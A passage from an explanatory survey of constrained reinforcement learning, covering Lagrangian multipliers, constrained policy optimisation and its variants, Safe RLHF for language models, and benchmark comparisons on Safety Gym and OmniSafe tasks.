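A designer can also reduce oscillation by raising the ordinary step size K_I, but returns fall if it is too high. In one run with K_I set too high, the multiplier λ jumped between its extremes, leaving the robot few rounds to improve at its task. Convergence proofs, however, require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many rounds of violations before λ adjusts.

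Damping can also help training settle on a mixture. Suppose the running total alone gives λ = 0.8 in the warehouse and the policy changes in small steps. The two routes tie at 0.8, so without damping the policy could drift between them. With damping, if the robot takes the shortcut slightly more than 40% of the time, its cost exceeds 0.2, the proportional term lifts λ above 0.8, and the next update shifts the policy towards the careful route. If it takes the shortcut less than 40% of the time, λ drops below 0.8 and the update shifts the policy towards the shortcut.

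An independent comparison in *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.72 with PID control and 16.65 without it, but 1% of episodes exceeded a cost of 83 with PID control, compared with 64 without it. The two papers used different underlying algorithms and tasks, so PID control may still help where oscillation is severe.

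### Limiting the cost, or requiring success

Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a critic, a second network that predicts future reward to help the agent judge its actions early in an episode. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, train the critic on the penalised reward r − λc, with penalty weight λ. They adjust λ separately, using the measured value of the quantity they want to limit. This allows limits on quantities that a critic can't easily predict, such as an average over the whole episode. They update the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest.

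The proof that training converges to a policy within the limit assumes that whenever no small change to the policy can reduce the penalty signal further, the policy already satisfies the limit. This holds for a robot that can always reduce its motor torque to zero, but not for one stuck in a corner where every small change of behaviour causes more collisions.

In the main experiment, six simulated robots had to keep their average motor torque below 25%. The method's results differed considerably between two of the robots.

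| | Half-cheetah: torque | Half-cheetah: reward | Walker: torque | Walker: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| λ = 0.00001 | 40.8% | 2,462.3 | 28.4% | 3,198.9 |
| λ = 0.1 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 13.6% | 823.5 |
| λ = 100 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 17.8% | 266.1 |
| Adaptive λ | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |

For the half-cheetah, the fixed weights produced either far too much torque or no reward, while the adaptive multiplier came close to the limit and kept about half of the unpenalised reward. For the walker, the run without a penalty ended within the limit and earned more than five times as much as the adaptive run. Perhaps the walker's torque was higher earlier in training, so λ grew and pushed the policy into a poor gait from which it didn't recover. With the adaptive multiplier, three of the six robots finished slightly above the 25% limit, so the final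 policy still needs to be checked against the limit even when the method is designed to meet it.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) reverse the arrangement in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. Their algorithm minimises the cost subject to a minimum return, and applies the multiplier to the reward. They wanted robots to stop switching their motors rapidly between extremes, which wastes energy and wears out parts. An untrained robot can't do its task, so the multiplier grows and training concentrates on the task. Once the robot reaches the required return, training can shift to smoother movement.

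With a required success rate of 0.76, the warehouse robot would use the same mixture as before and commit 0.2 violations per episode. If the manager raised the requirement to 0.9, the robot would have to take the shortcut in 75% of episodes and would average 0.375 violations per episode. This arrangement doesn't cap violations, so it is better suited to reducing energy use and wear than to preventing injuries.

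Bohez and colleagues also replace the single multiplier with a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. A robot that alternates between running and standing still can meet a requirement on its average speed, but not a requirement on its speed at every moment. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea to safety, because a limit on total cost doesn't guarantee safety in each state.

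### Constrained training of language models

Researchers brought the Lagrangian method to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. If people give one overall judgement, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

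In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), workers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learned to predict helpfulness, and its output served as the reward. Another learned to predict harm, and its output served as the cost, which was positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. The algorithm then alternated between updating the language model and updating the penalty weight λ.

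Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to require a cost of at most zero for every response. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead. Because costs can be negative here, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero. The designer can require a lower average to make harmful responses rarer, but the constraint still doesn't rule them out.

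Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave both harmful and harmless answers, through three rounds of training with an adjustable penalty weight. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original, although a model that starts out with many harmful answers has plenty of room to improve on both. Dai and colleagues also report a better balance between helpfulness and harmlessness than they got with fixed weights.

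Later work has mainly tried to strengthen the guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that adjust λ without first fitting a reward model and can handle conversations of any length. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers methods that try out slightly altered copies of the model and ask people to judge them. These copies may be harmful even if the main model isn't, so the paper requires every version that runs during training to meet the constraints, and proves that its algorithm achieves this with high probability.

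*SafeDojo* (2026) adapts the group-relative training that Shen used. It trains models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It compares several attempts at a task, calculates one set of advantages from their rewards and another from their costs, and rescales each set separately. It then combines the two sets with a multiplier that rises when the average cost exceeds a budget.

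The separate rescaling changes what the multiplier means. In the earlier eight-attempt example, the violating attempts earned 0.9 and the compliant ones 0.7, so an ordinary penalty favours compliance once λ exceeds 0.2. After separate rescaling, the two sets of advantages are identical, so the break-even multiplier is 1. It would still be 1 if the violating attempts had earned 9, which makes it easier to use one multiplier for tasks with different rewards.

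If every attempt in a group violates at the same cost, an adaptive multiplier has no effect on that group, however high the multiplier rises. The same is true of a fixed penalty. An agent that already violates nearly every time would therefore probably be as hard to repair with an adaptive multiplier as with Shen's fixed penalty. Shen did not train any agents with an adaptive multiplier, and his tasks would be good for testing this.

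### Should constraints be the default?

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that designers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. It gives three reasons: there may be no fixed penalty weight that solves the constrained problem, a suitable weight takes a lot of work to find if one exists, and a penalty lets training sacrifice the requirement for better performance.

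Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the first reason by minimising cos(x) between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a limit. With any weight below 1, the penalised solution ignores the limit completely, and with any weight above 1 it is x = 0, which is needlessly strict. The same jump occurs in the warehouse at λ = 0.8. There, however, the best mixture ties for the best penalised score at the right weight, whereas the correct answer to the cosine problem does not do so at any weight. The ordinary Lagrangian method also fails on the cosine problem, and Ramirez and colleagues solve it only after adding enough proportional control.

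To illustrate the second reason, they trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then adjusted a multiplier instead, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of the 20 runs reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that met the requirement most closely. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15, but that would take more runs. Adjusting the multiplier made each run only about 5% slower.

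The third reason is accountability. Raising d from 0.01 to 0.05 openly permits more violations, but lowering λ from 1 to 0.7 can have the same effect and look like routine tuning. A designer can avoid most of this problem by writing down a limit, training with several fixed weights and rejecting every agent that exceeds the limit. The limit is then just as public, although it is applied only after training.

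Ramirez and colleagues also discuss the case against their position. Some quantities have no natural threshold, and a penalty suits those better. Fixed penalties are simpler and often good enough. Constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and the damping that prevents this adds more settings to tune. An agent that meets a limit in training may still exceed it in new situations. They answer that penalties share this last weakness, and that the difficulty of constrained training is a reason to develop better algorithms, not to solve an easier problem instead.

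That answer is less convincing for a designer who needs a working robot now, as the walker's result shows. A fixed weight that happens to produce a safe and capable agent is worth keeping, even if it has theoretical defects. The argument for a limit is strongest when each training run is expensive and the acceptable level of violations is known in advance. In the warehouse, that suggests limiting how often the robot comes too close to people and using an ordinary penalty for the electricity it uses.

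## Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight only after the average cost has gone over the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to stay near or below the limit, because a robot that learns around people can hurt them before training ends. Their algorithm, CPO, predicts how possible updates would change the return and the cost, then chooses the one with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost stays within the limit.

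### Predicting the effect of an update

The predictions use advantages. Here each action in each state has its own advantage, whereas group-relative training assigns one to a whole attempt. The reward advantage of an action is how much more future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows its current policy than if it follows the current policy from the start. The cost advantage is the same difference for cost.

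To calculate a new policy's return exactly, researchers would average the reward advantages of its actions over the states it would visit, divide by 1 − γ to turn the average per time step into a discounted total, and add the current policy's return. The same calculation works for cost. However, the agent hasn't run the new policy yet, so CPO averages over the states in the latest batch, which the current policy visited. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, this estimate has the same value and slope as the true return at the current policy. It is therefore accurate for small changes and less reliable for large ones. If the warehouse robot has rarely entered the packing area, its data contain little information about how many people it would meet there.

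For this reason, CPO restricts each update to a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. It measures closeness by the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. CPO requires the average divergence over the states in the batch to be no more than a small number δ. With δ = 0.01, a robot that chooses the shortcut half the time could increase that to about 57% in one update.

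The whole problem for one update is then:

maximise the new policy's average reward advantage,

subject to J_c(π) + (its average cost advantage)/(1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL divergence from π ≤ δ.

Without the cost condition, this is trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier algorithm for tasks with no safety limit.

### Calculating the step

A neural network has thousands of parameters or more, which makes the exact problem impractical to solve. CPO solves an approximation that is accurate for small steps. It treats the predicted reward and cost as straight lines, with slopes g and b. Each is a list with one number per parameter. The divergence needs a quadratic approximation, because both its value and its slope are zero at the current policy. A matrix H describes how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. If the current cost differs from the limit by e = J_c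 − d, the problem for a step x becomes

maximise g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

When this problem has a solution, the solution has the form

x = (1/μ)H⁻¹(g − λb),

where μ sets the length of the step and λ is a penalty weight. A CPO update is therefore a penalised update whose weight the algorithm calculates afresh from the current slopes and the current distance to the limit. A Lagrangian method instead carries its multiplier over from one round to the next. With a single limit, Achiam and colleagues give a formula for λ and μ. With several limits, CPO solves a small optimisation problem that has one variable for each limit and one for the trust region.

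Suppose a policy has two parameters, with a reward slope of (1, 1) and a cost slope of (1, 0). Raising either parameter increases the reward, but raising the first also increases the cost. For simplicity, assume the trust region allows any step of length 1 or less.

Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), which raises the predicted reward by 1.41 and the predicted cost by 0.71. If the policy is exactly at its cost limit, the first parameter can't increase, and decreasing it would lose reward. The best step is then (0, 1), which raises the reward by 1 and leaves the cost unchanged. The corresponding penalty weight is λ = 1, since (1, 1) − 1 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The best step changes when the policy starts elsewhere.

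| Current cost | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the limit | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | +0.71 | 0 |
| 0.3 below | (0.30, 0.95) | +1.25 | +0.30 | 0.69 |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | +1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.50, 0.87) | +0.37 | −0.50 | 1.58 |
| 1.5 above | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 | none (recovery step) |

Reward and cost can therefore rise together under CPO too. While cost is well below the limit, λ is zero and cost has no effect on the policy updates. λ becomes positive only once the step that would be best without the limit would push cost past it.

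Suppose the warehouse robot's policy has a single parameter, the share of episodes in which it takes the shortcut, and the limit is 0.2 violations per episode. Starting from the careful route, CPO increases this share to 40%, the best mixture within the limit, and stops there. The calculated λ then equals the break-even weight of 0.8. CPO's final policy is itself this mixture, whereas the Lagrangian robot reached it only as an average over rounds. With real data, errors in the estimated cost would make the share fluctuate around 40%.

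### The backtracking check and the recovery step

The calculated step can still violate the cost limit or the trust region, because the linear and quadratic approximations are inexact. CPO therefore uses the original estimates to check whether the proposed policy satisfies both. If it doesn't, the algorithm shortens the step by a constant factor and checks again, up to a set number of times.

This check can detect errors in the approximations of the two conditions. Because it uses the same batch as the prediction, however, it cannot detect a hazard in states that the current policy never visited. The agent can discover such a hazard only by running the new policy in new episodes.

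Sometimes a policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region has a predicted cost at or below d. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the cost has to fall by 1.5 but can fall by only 1. CPO then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the predicted cost fastest:

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b.

In the example, this leaves the policy 0.5 above the limit. A policy that is only slightly over the limit doesn't need the recovery step, so the next update can use the ordinary method again. That update brings the predicted cost down to the limit and still gains some reward.

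Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin. They trained a second network to predict the probability that the agent would enter an unsafe state within a few time steps, added this probability to the cost, and applied the limit to the sum. This makes the cost graded, so it rises as the agent approaches a hazard.

### How far one update can exceed the limit

If CPO solves its update problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

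J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the current one.

The formula adds a bound on the predicted cost to a bound on the prediction error. The update problem requires the predicted cost to be at most d. The prediction error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and a trust region of size δ keeps that difference at or below √(δ/2). Multiplying 2 by √(δ/2) gives the √(2δ) in the formula.

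With the ordinary settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is

0.141 × 0.99 × ε/0.0001 ≈ 1,400ε.

If the cost is at most 1 per time step, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.07, and the higher the limit d, the smaller ε has to be. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the possible excess about 5,600ε and the largest possible cost 200, so ε would have to be below about 0.036.

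Whether ε is that small depends on the task. If the KL divergence is at most 0.01 in every state, a stricter condition than CPO's limit on the average, then ε is at most 0.071 times the largest difference in expected future cost between two actions in the same state. If a wrong action leads to one extra unsafe time step, that difference is 1 and the bound allows an excess of 99, barely less than the largest possible cost of 100. With ten extra unsafe time steps, the bound allows 990, which is far above that maximum and so guarantees nothing. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 in the first case, the designer would have to cut δ to about 0.0001, which makes each policy update about a tenth as large.

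The bound is therefore rarely tighter than the largest possible cost in ordinary settings. It does show that the worst-case excess over the limit shrinks to zero as the trust region shrinks. The excess also doesn't accumulate across updates, because the formula measures it from the limit d and not from the previous policy's cost. But the bound assumes exact solutions and exact averages, while the working algorithm approximates the solution and estimates the averages from a batch. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that would guarantee that the return never falls and the cost never exceeds the limit, but they don't use it because its steps would be too small when γ is close to 1.

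CPO's limit is hard only in the sense that the algorithm applies it at every update. It does so approximately, and like any limit on expected cost, the limit allows individual violations. In one of the original tasks, an agent collects apples among bombs and may touch an average of 0.1 bombs per episode. Each update uses about 3,300 episodes, so an agent exactly at the limit touches about 330 bombs between updates. A designer who needs to rule out such events has to use a stricter kind of limit or a safeguard outside the policy.

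### The original experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In the Circle tasks, the agent earns the most reward by running quickly along a wide circle, but it incurs a cost of 1 at every time step outside a narrow strip through the middle. There are no walls, so only the cost discourages it from leaving the strip. In the Gather tasks, it earns 10 points per apple and incurs a cost of 1 per bomb. The agents were a simple moving point, a four-legged robot called the ant, and a humanoid.

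| Task | Layout | Limit on expected cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle of radius 15, strip 5 wide | 5 | 50–65 |
| Ant-Circle | Circle of radius 10, strip 6 wide | 10 | 500 |
| Humanoid-Circle | Circle of radius 10, strip 5 wide | 10 | 1,000 |
| Point-Gather | 2 apples, 8 bombs | 0.1 | 15 |
| Ant-Gather | 8 apples, 8 bombs | 0.2 | 500 |

The learning curves cover five training runs per agent in the point tasks and ten in the others. TRPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limit in these tasks, so the limit conflicted with the reward. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at it in the two point tasks. The cost in these curves includes the safety margin, except in Point-Gather, which used no margin. In a separate comparison of the true cost, CPO without the margin came close to meeting the limit, and adding the margin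 removed most of the excess.

The main competitor to CPO was a Lagrangian method with the same trust region. It usually ended training within the limit but often exceeded it along the way. In Ant-Circle, it stayed roughly within the limit until the ant learned to run, at around the 350th update, when the cost rose sharply. Task skill and violations clearly rose together here under an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier started at zero and would have grown little while the ant could barely move, so the penalty was probably close to zero when the ant began to run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the point tasks prevented violations but could substantially reduce the return.

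The competitor's results also depended on the step size for its multiplier. Achiam and colleagues tried 0.001 and 0.01 and reported results for 0.01, which worked better. A wider search might have narrowed the gap. CPO doesn't need this setting, but it needed other tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, Achiam and colleagues had to shorten the period over which the algorithm attributes later costs to an action, because otherwise it greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

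"Constrained Policy Optimization" also compared CPO to fixed penalties with weights of 1, 5 and 50. In Ant-Circle, agents trained with a weight of 1 maximised the reward but accumulated very high costs. With a weight of 5, they minimised the cost and never learned to earn any reward. A suitable fixed weight, if there is one, must lie in the narrow range between 1 and 5, where no weights were tested. CPO can avoid the search for such a weight, because it calculated suitable weights itself from a cost limit of 10.

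### Getting back within the limit

CPO's update problem has no solution when the trust region contains no policy within the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which gives up reward. Several later algorithms handle this situation differently.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two stages. Its algorithm, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then projects the result onto the limit by moving to the closest policy whose predicted cost is acceptable. In the two-parameter example with the policy at its limit, the first stage gives (0.71, 0.71) and the second gives (0, 0.71). PCPO gains 0.71 in reward, while CPO gains 1, because PCPO doesn't use the room in the trust region that the projection frees up.

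Its advantage is that it needs no separate recovery step. If the policy is 1.5 above the limit, the projection lands on (−1.5, 0.71), which brings the predicted cost down to the limit in one update. But this step is 1.66 long, so it ends outside the trust region, where the predictions are less reliable. The paper's worst-case bound reflects this by growing with the size of the existing violation. In this example, the bound is 1.8 times as large as for a policy within the limit, if ε is the same.

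The result also depends on how PCPO measures the distance between policies. It can compare either their network parameters or their action probabilities, and the two versions can converge to different policies. The proof of the worst-case bound applies to the version that compares probabilities.

*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes FCPO, which keeps the trust region but replaces the limit in each update with an exact penalty, σ times the predicted excess over the limit. The penalty doesn't rule out any policy, so the problem always has a solution. For a policy 0.5 above the limit, CPO calculates a λ of 1.58, and FCPO takes the same step as CPO with any σ at least that large. When no step can reach the limit, σ determines how much reward the algorithm gives up to reduce the cost. The table shows this for a policy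 1.5 above the limit.

| Method | Step | Predicted change in cost | Predicted change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, recovery step | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| PCPO | (−1.50, 0.71) | −1.50 | −0.79 |
| FCPO, σ = 2 | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 0 |
| FCPO, σ = 10 | (−0.99, 0.11) | −0.99 | −0.88 |

The designer therefore has to choose a penalty weight again, although any sufficiently large value works near the limit. Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough σ, violations never increase from one update to the next, whatever the starting policy. As with CPO, the proof covers a version whose steps can be very small, while the practical algorithm uses a trust region instead. It solves each update with ADMM, which splits the problem into simpler parts and alternates between them.

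A different approach is to prevent the policy from leaving the safe set. CPO's measure of distance between policies ignores safety, so its trust region can include policies that exceed the cost limit. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces C-TRPO, which changes the measure so that every trust region excludes unsafe policies, even those that behave much like the current one. The calculation takes no longer than CPO's. The paper also proves that a continuous-time version converges to the best safe policy. A real run can still exceed the limit because the algorithm estimates the cost from a batch, so the paper claims only to make violations smaller.

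### Simpler calculations

H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters, so inverting it directly takes too much computation for large networks. CPO instead approximates the products it needs with the conjugate gradient method. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, point out that this adds an error to those from the limited batch and from the linear and quadratic approximations. Together, these errors often make CPO take additional steps to recover from violations. Ray and colleagues found that, despite its extra mathematics, CPO did poorly on Safety Gym compared with Lagrangian methods.

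Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, FOCOPS, first works out the best update as if the policy could be any table of probabilities instead of a network. That problem has a solution of a simple form:

new probability of an action ∝ current probability × exp[(A_r − λA_c)/τ],

where A_r and A_c are the action's reward and cost advantages, λ is the penalty weight, and τ controls how far the probabilities move. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate these probabilities by ordinary gradient descent, which requires only slopes and no matrix.

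Suppose the warehouse robot currently takes the shortcut half the time. Relative to the robot's current average, the shortcut has a reward advantage of 0.2 and a cost advantage of 0.25, while the careful route has advantages of −0.2 and −0.25. With τ = 1, the new probability of taking the shortcut is 60% at λ = 0, 50% at the break-even weight of λ = 0.8, and 35% at λ = 2.

In theory, FOCOPS should recalculate λ and τ for each update, but this takes too much computation in large problems. Zhang and colleagues keep τ fixed and adjust λ with essentially the same running rule as a Lagrangian method. Unlike CPO, FOCOPS therefore does not calculate the weight afresh for each update, and its multiplier can again lag. It limits the effect by excluding states where the policy has already moved too far, and by ending an update early if the average divergence exceeds δ. The best τ in the paper's tests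 was 1.5, and other values reduced performance by 7.4% on average.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) simplifies the calculation further. Its algorithm, P3O, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that replaces the trust region with clipping. Once an update has changed an action's probability by a set proportion, clipping removes any benefit from changing it further in the same direction. P3O clips both the reward and the cost terms, and adds an exact penalty on the predicted cost above the limit. An ordinary optimiser can then train the network on a single formula.

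The P3O paper reports stable learning over a wide range of penalty weights. In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2024) object that P3O can need arbitrarily large weights to meet the limit, which may cause large estimation errors. They also note that a penalty which starts only at the limit makes an agent's behaviour change abruptly there. Their algorithm adds a quadratic term so that the penalty begins λ/β below the limit, where β sets the term's strength. With λ = 1 and β = 10, the penalty begins when the agent's predicted cost is still 0.1 below the limit.

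Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, return to the Lagrangian method and try to make it recover faster. They argue that the right correction depends on how steeply the cost changes with the policy's parameters. Where the cost is almost flat, a small correction achieves little, and where it is steep, the same correction overshoots. During a violation, CSPO therefore adds to the multiplier an extra weight of

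α × (excess over the limit)/(slope of the cost)²,

where α is the fraction of the excess that the correction should remove. With an excess of 0.1 and α = 0.5, the extra weight is 0.2 if the slope is 0.5, but only 0.0125 if the slope is 2. Belouadah and colleagues aim to remove only part of the excess at a time because the slope is itself a noisy estimate.

Like the proportional term in PID control, this extra weight responds immediately to the current violation, so CSPO can shorten the time an agent spends over the limit. The weight is zero whenever the cost is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem, but it also can't prevent the first violation.

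## Comparing the methods on simulated robots

In the original CPO experiments, CPO kept costs close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method often exceeded it during training. In November 2019, Ray and colleagues trained both kinds of method on Safety Gym, where the Lagrangian methods mostly met the limit and CPO usually didn't. Joshua Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper and a joint first author of the later one, so the second result doesn't come from a rival group.

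### The Safety Gym results

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides across a flat surface, with one control for turning and another for driving. Car must coordinate two powered wheels. Doggo walks on four legs, each with three controls. Each robot does all three tasks: goals, buttons and boxes. Besides the forbidden circles, the button tasks contain wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, and the box tasks contain rigid pillars.

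Three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles make 18 environments in which a robot can behave unsafely. The simulator rearranges the obstacles before every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, or 2.5%. They trained each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds, for 10 million steps with Point and Car and 100 million with Doggo.

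The comparison covers five methods: PPO and TRPO trained on task reward alone, the same two with an adaptive multiplier, and CPO. Because returns and costs differ greatly between environments, every result was divided by reward-only PPO's result in the same environment before averaging. The violation score is an agent's excess over the cost limit divided by PPO's excess, or 0 if the agent is within the limit. For example, with a limit of 25, if PPO ends at a cost of 85 and another agent at 40, the other agent scores 15/60 = 0.25. The cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training, also relative to PPO.

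| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

PPO and TRPO received no information about the cost. Their scores show that being good at these tasks doesn't make an agent safe, but they aren't evidence that penalties fail. Ray and colleagues didn't test a fixed penalty, so the table can't show whether a well-chosen weight would have matched the adaptive ones.

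The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept much more of the return, but its excess cost was 59% of PPO's. The results also differed greatly between robots, which the averages don't show.

| Return / violation | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
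| CPO | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit almost exactly but earned no return. PPO without a constraint learned to walk and earned high returns, so walking itself wasn't the obstacle. The multiplier may have risen too early. Ray and colleagues designed Doggo so that even random movements carry it some distance, so it can enter hazards before it learns to walk to a goal. At that stage there is little reward to outweigh the penalty, as with the warehouse robot that learns to stay parked.

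CPO failed differently with Doggo. Its return was about half of PPO's, and it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, even though PPO does not take the cost into account.

### Whether costs rose without a penalty

The violation scores are for agents at the end of training, so they don't show whether the unconstrained agents became less safe as they became more skilled. In the navigation tasks, an untrained robot already enters forbidden circles as it wanders about. Training could teach it to leave them sooner, or to cross more of them on its way to the goals.

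The direction is clearer in Safety-Gymnasium, a later collection that includes versions of the Safety Gym tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit. The runners earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost for going too fast. An untrained runner can barely move, so its cost almost certainly starts near zero. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results from an open-source library, lists the average cost per episode after 10 million steps of unconstrained PPO:

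| Runner | Cost after training |
|---|---|
| Humanoid | 960 |
| Ant | 958 |
| Half-cheetah | 919 |
| Walker | 903 |
| Hopper | 550 |
| Swimmer | 165 |

Return and cost must therefore have risen together in all six tasks. This was almost inevitable, because the agents had no penalty and speed both earned the reward and caused the cost.

### Why CPO did worse than in its own paper

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's lack of success to approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than those in which CPO had succeeded. They note that the Lagrangian methods worked despite their own approximation errors, a result that contradicts the earlier paper.

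The two studies also used CPO differently. Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin, which had removed most of CPO's remaining excess in the original experiments. They also used fewer episodes per batch. For Point and Car, a batch contained 30 episodes (30,000 steps), compared with about 3,300 much shorter episodes in the original task with apples and bombs. If the standard deviation of cost across episodes is 40, an average over 30 episodes is typically off by about 7, which is more than a quarter of the limit.

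Noise alone doesn't explain why CPO ended above the limit, because noise would push the cost to either side. A likely reason is that CPO recalculates its penalty weight from scratch at every update and so doesn't correct for repeated errors. Suppose it always predicts a cost 10 below the actual result. Starting from a cost of 35, it chooses an update that should lower the cost to 25, but the cost stays at 35, and the next update fails in the same way. A Lagrangian multiplier would keep rising as long as the measured cost stayed above 25. Neither paper tests this explanation.

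Later researchers mostly side with Ray and colleagues. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey also attribute CPO's weak performance to approximation errors. OmniSafe's results suggest both of the conflicting findings were right for their own tasks. With a cost limit of 25, CPO finished within the limit in all six running tasks, with costs between 0.2 and 21.9, and above it in all eight navigation tasks, with costs between 28.8 and 48.9. A running robot can meet a speed limit by controlling its own body, whereas a robot navigating among hazards has to react to a layout it has never seen.

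The gap is smaller in more recent figures. When Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods, CPO's costs in four navigation tasks were 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3. Three of these are within 10% of the limit, so CPO does restrain the robot in these tasks, but its costs persistently run slightly over the limit.

### How much return is left within the limit

The next table gives OmniSafe's results for the eight navigation tasks, with the return first and the cost in brackets. The number after each task's name is its level of difficulty. The last column is for a version of TRPO that ends an episode once the robot has used up its cost allowance.

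| Task | TRPO, no constraint | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Early ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals 1 | 27.2 (46) | 18.5 (23) | 20.5 (29) | 16.3 (22) |
| Car, goals 1 | 36.6 (56) | 27.0 (27) | 25.5 (43) | 22.1 (18) |
| Point, goals 2 | 25.6 (202) | 4.6 (26) | 2.5 (41) | 8.6 (25) |
| Car, goals 2 | 32.2 (191) | 3.7 (40) | 3.6 (33) | 7.1 (23) |
| Point, buttons 1 | 30.6 (134) | 6.9 (31) | 4.0 (40) | 9.5 (25) |
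| Car, buttons 1 | 22.0 (343) | −0.4 (38) | 0.8 (38) | 4.3 (25) |
| Point, buttons 2 | 28.8 (170) | 5.4 (25) | 5.1 (49) | 8.4 (25) |
| Car, buttons 2 | 20.5 (316) | −1.7 (20) | 0.2 (49) | 5.1 (25) |

In the two easier goal tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian achieved about 70% of the unconstrained return, with a safety cost close to the limit. In the other six tasks, it achieved less than a quarter of the unconstrained return. Its return was negative in the button tasks with the Car robot, because moving away from the target lowers the reward.

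In those six harder tasks, ending the episode early produced a higher return than any method that let the episode continue. The robot wasn't necessarily careful, though. In five of the tasks, its cost was exactly 25 in every test episode, so it used up its whole allowance each time and then had to stop. Stopping is a reasonable solution for a warehouse robot that can stand still until somebody resets it, but not for a drone in mid-air.

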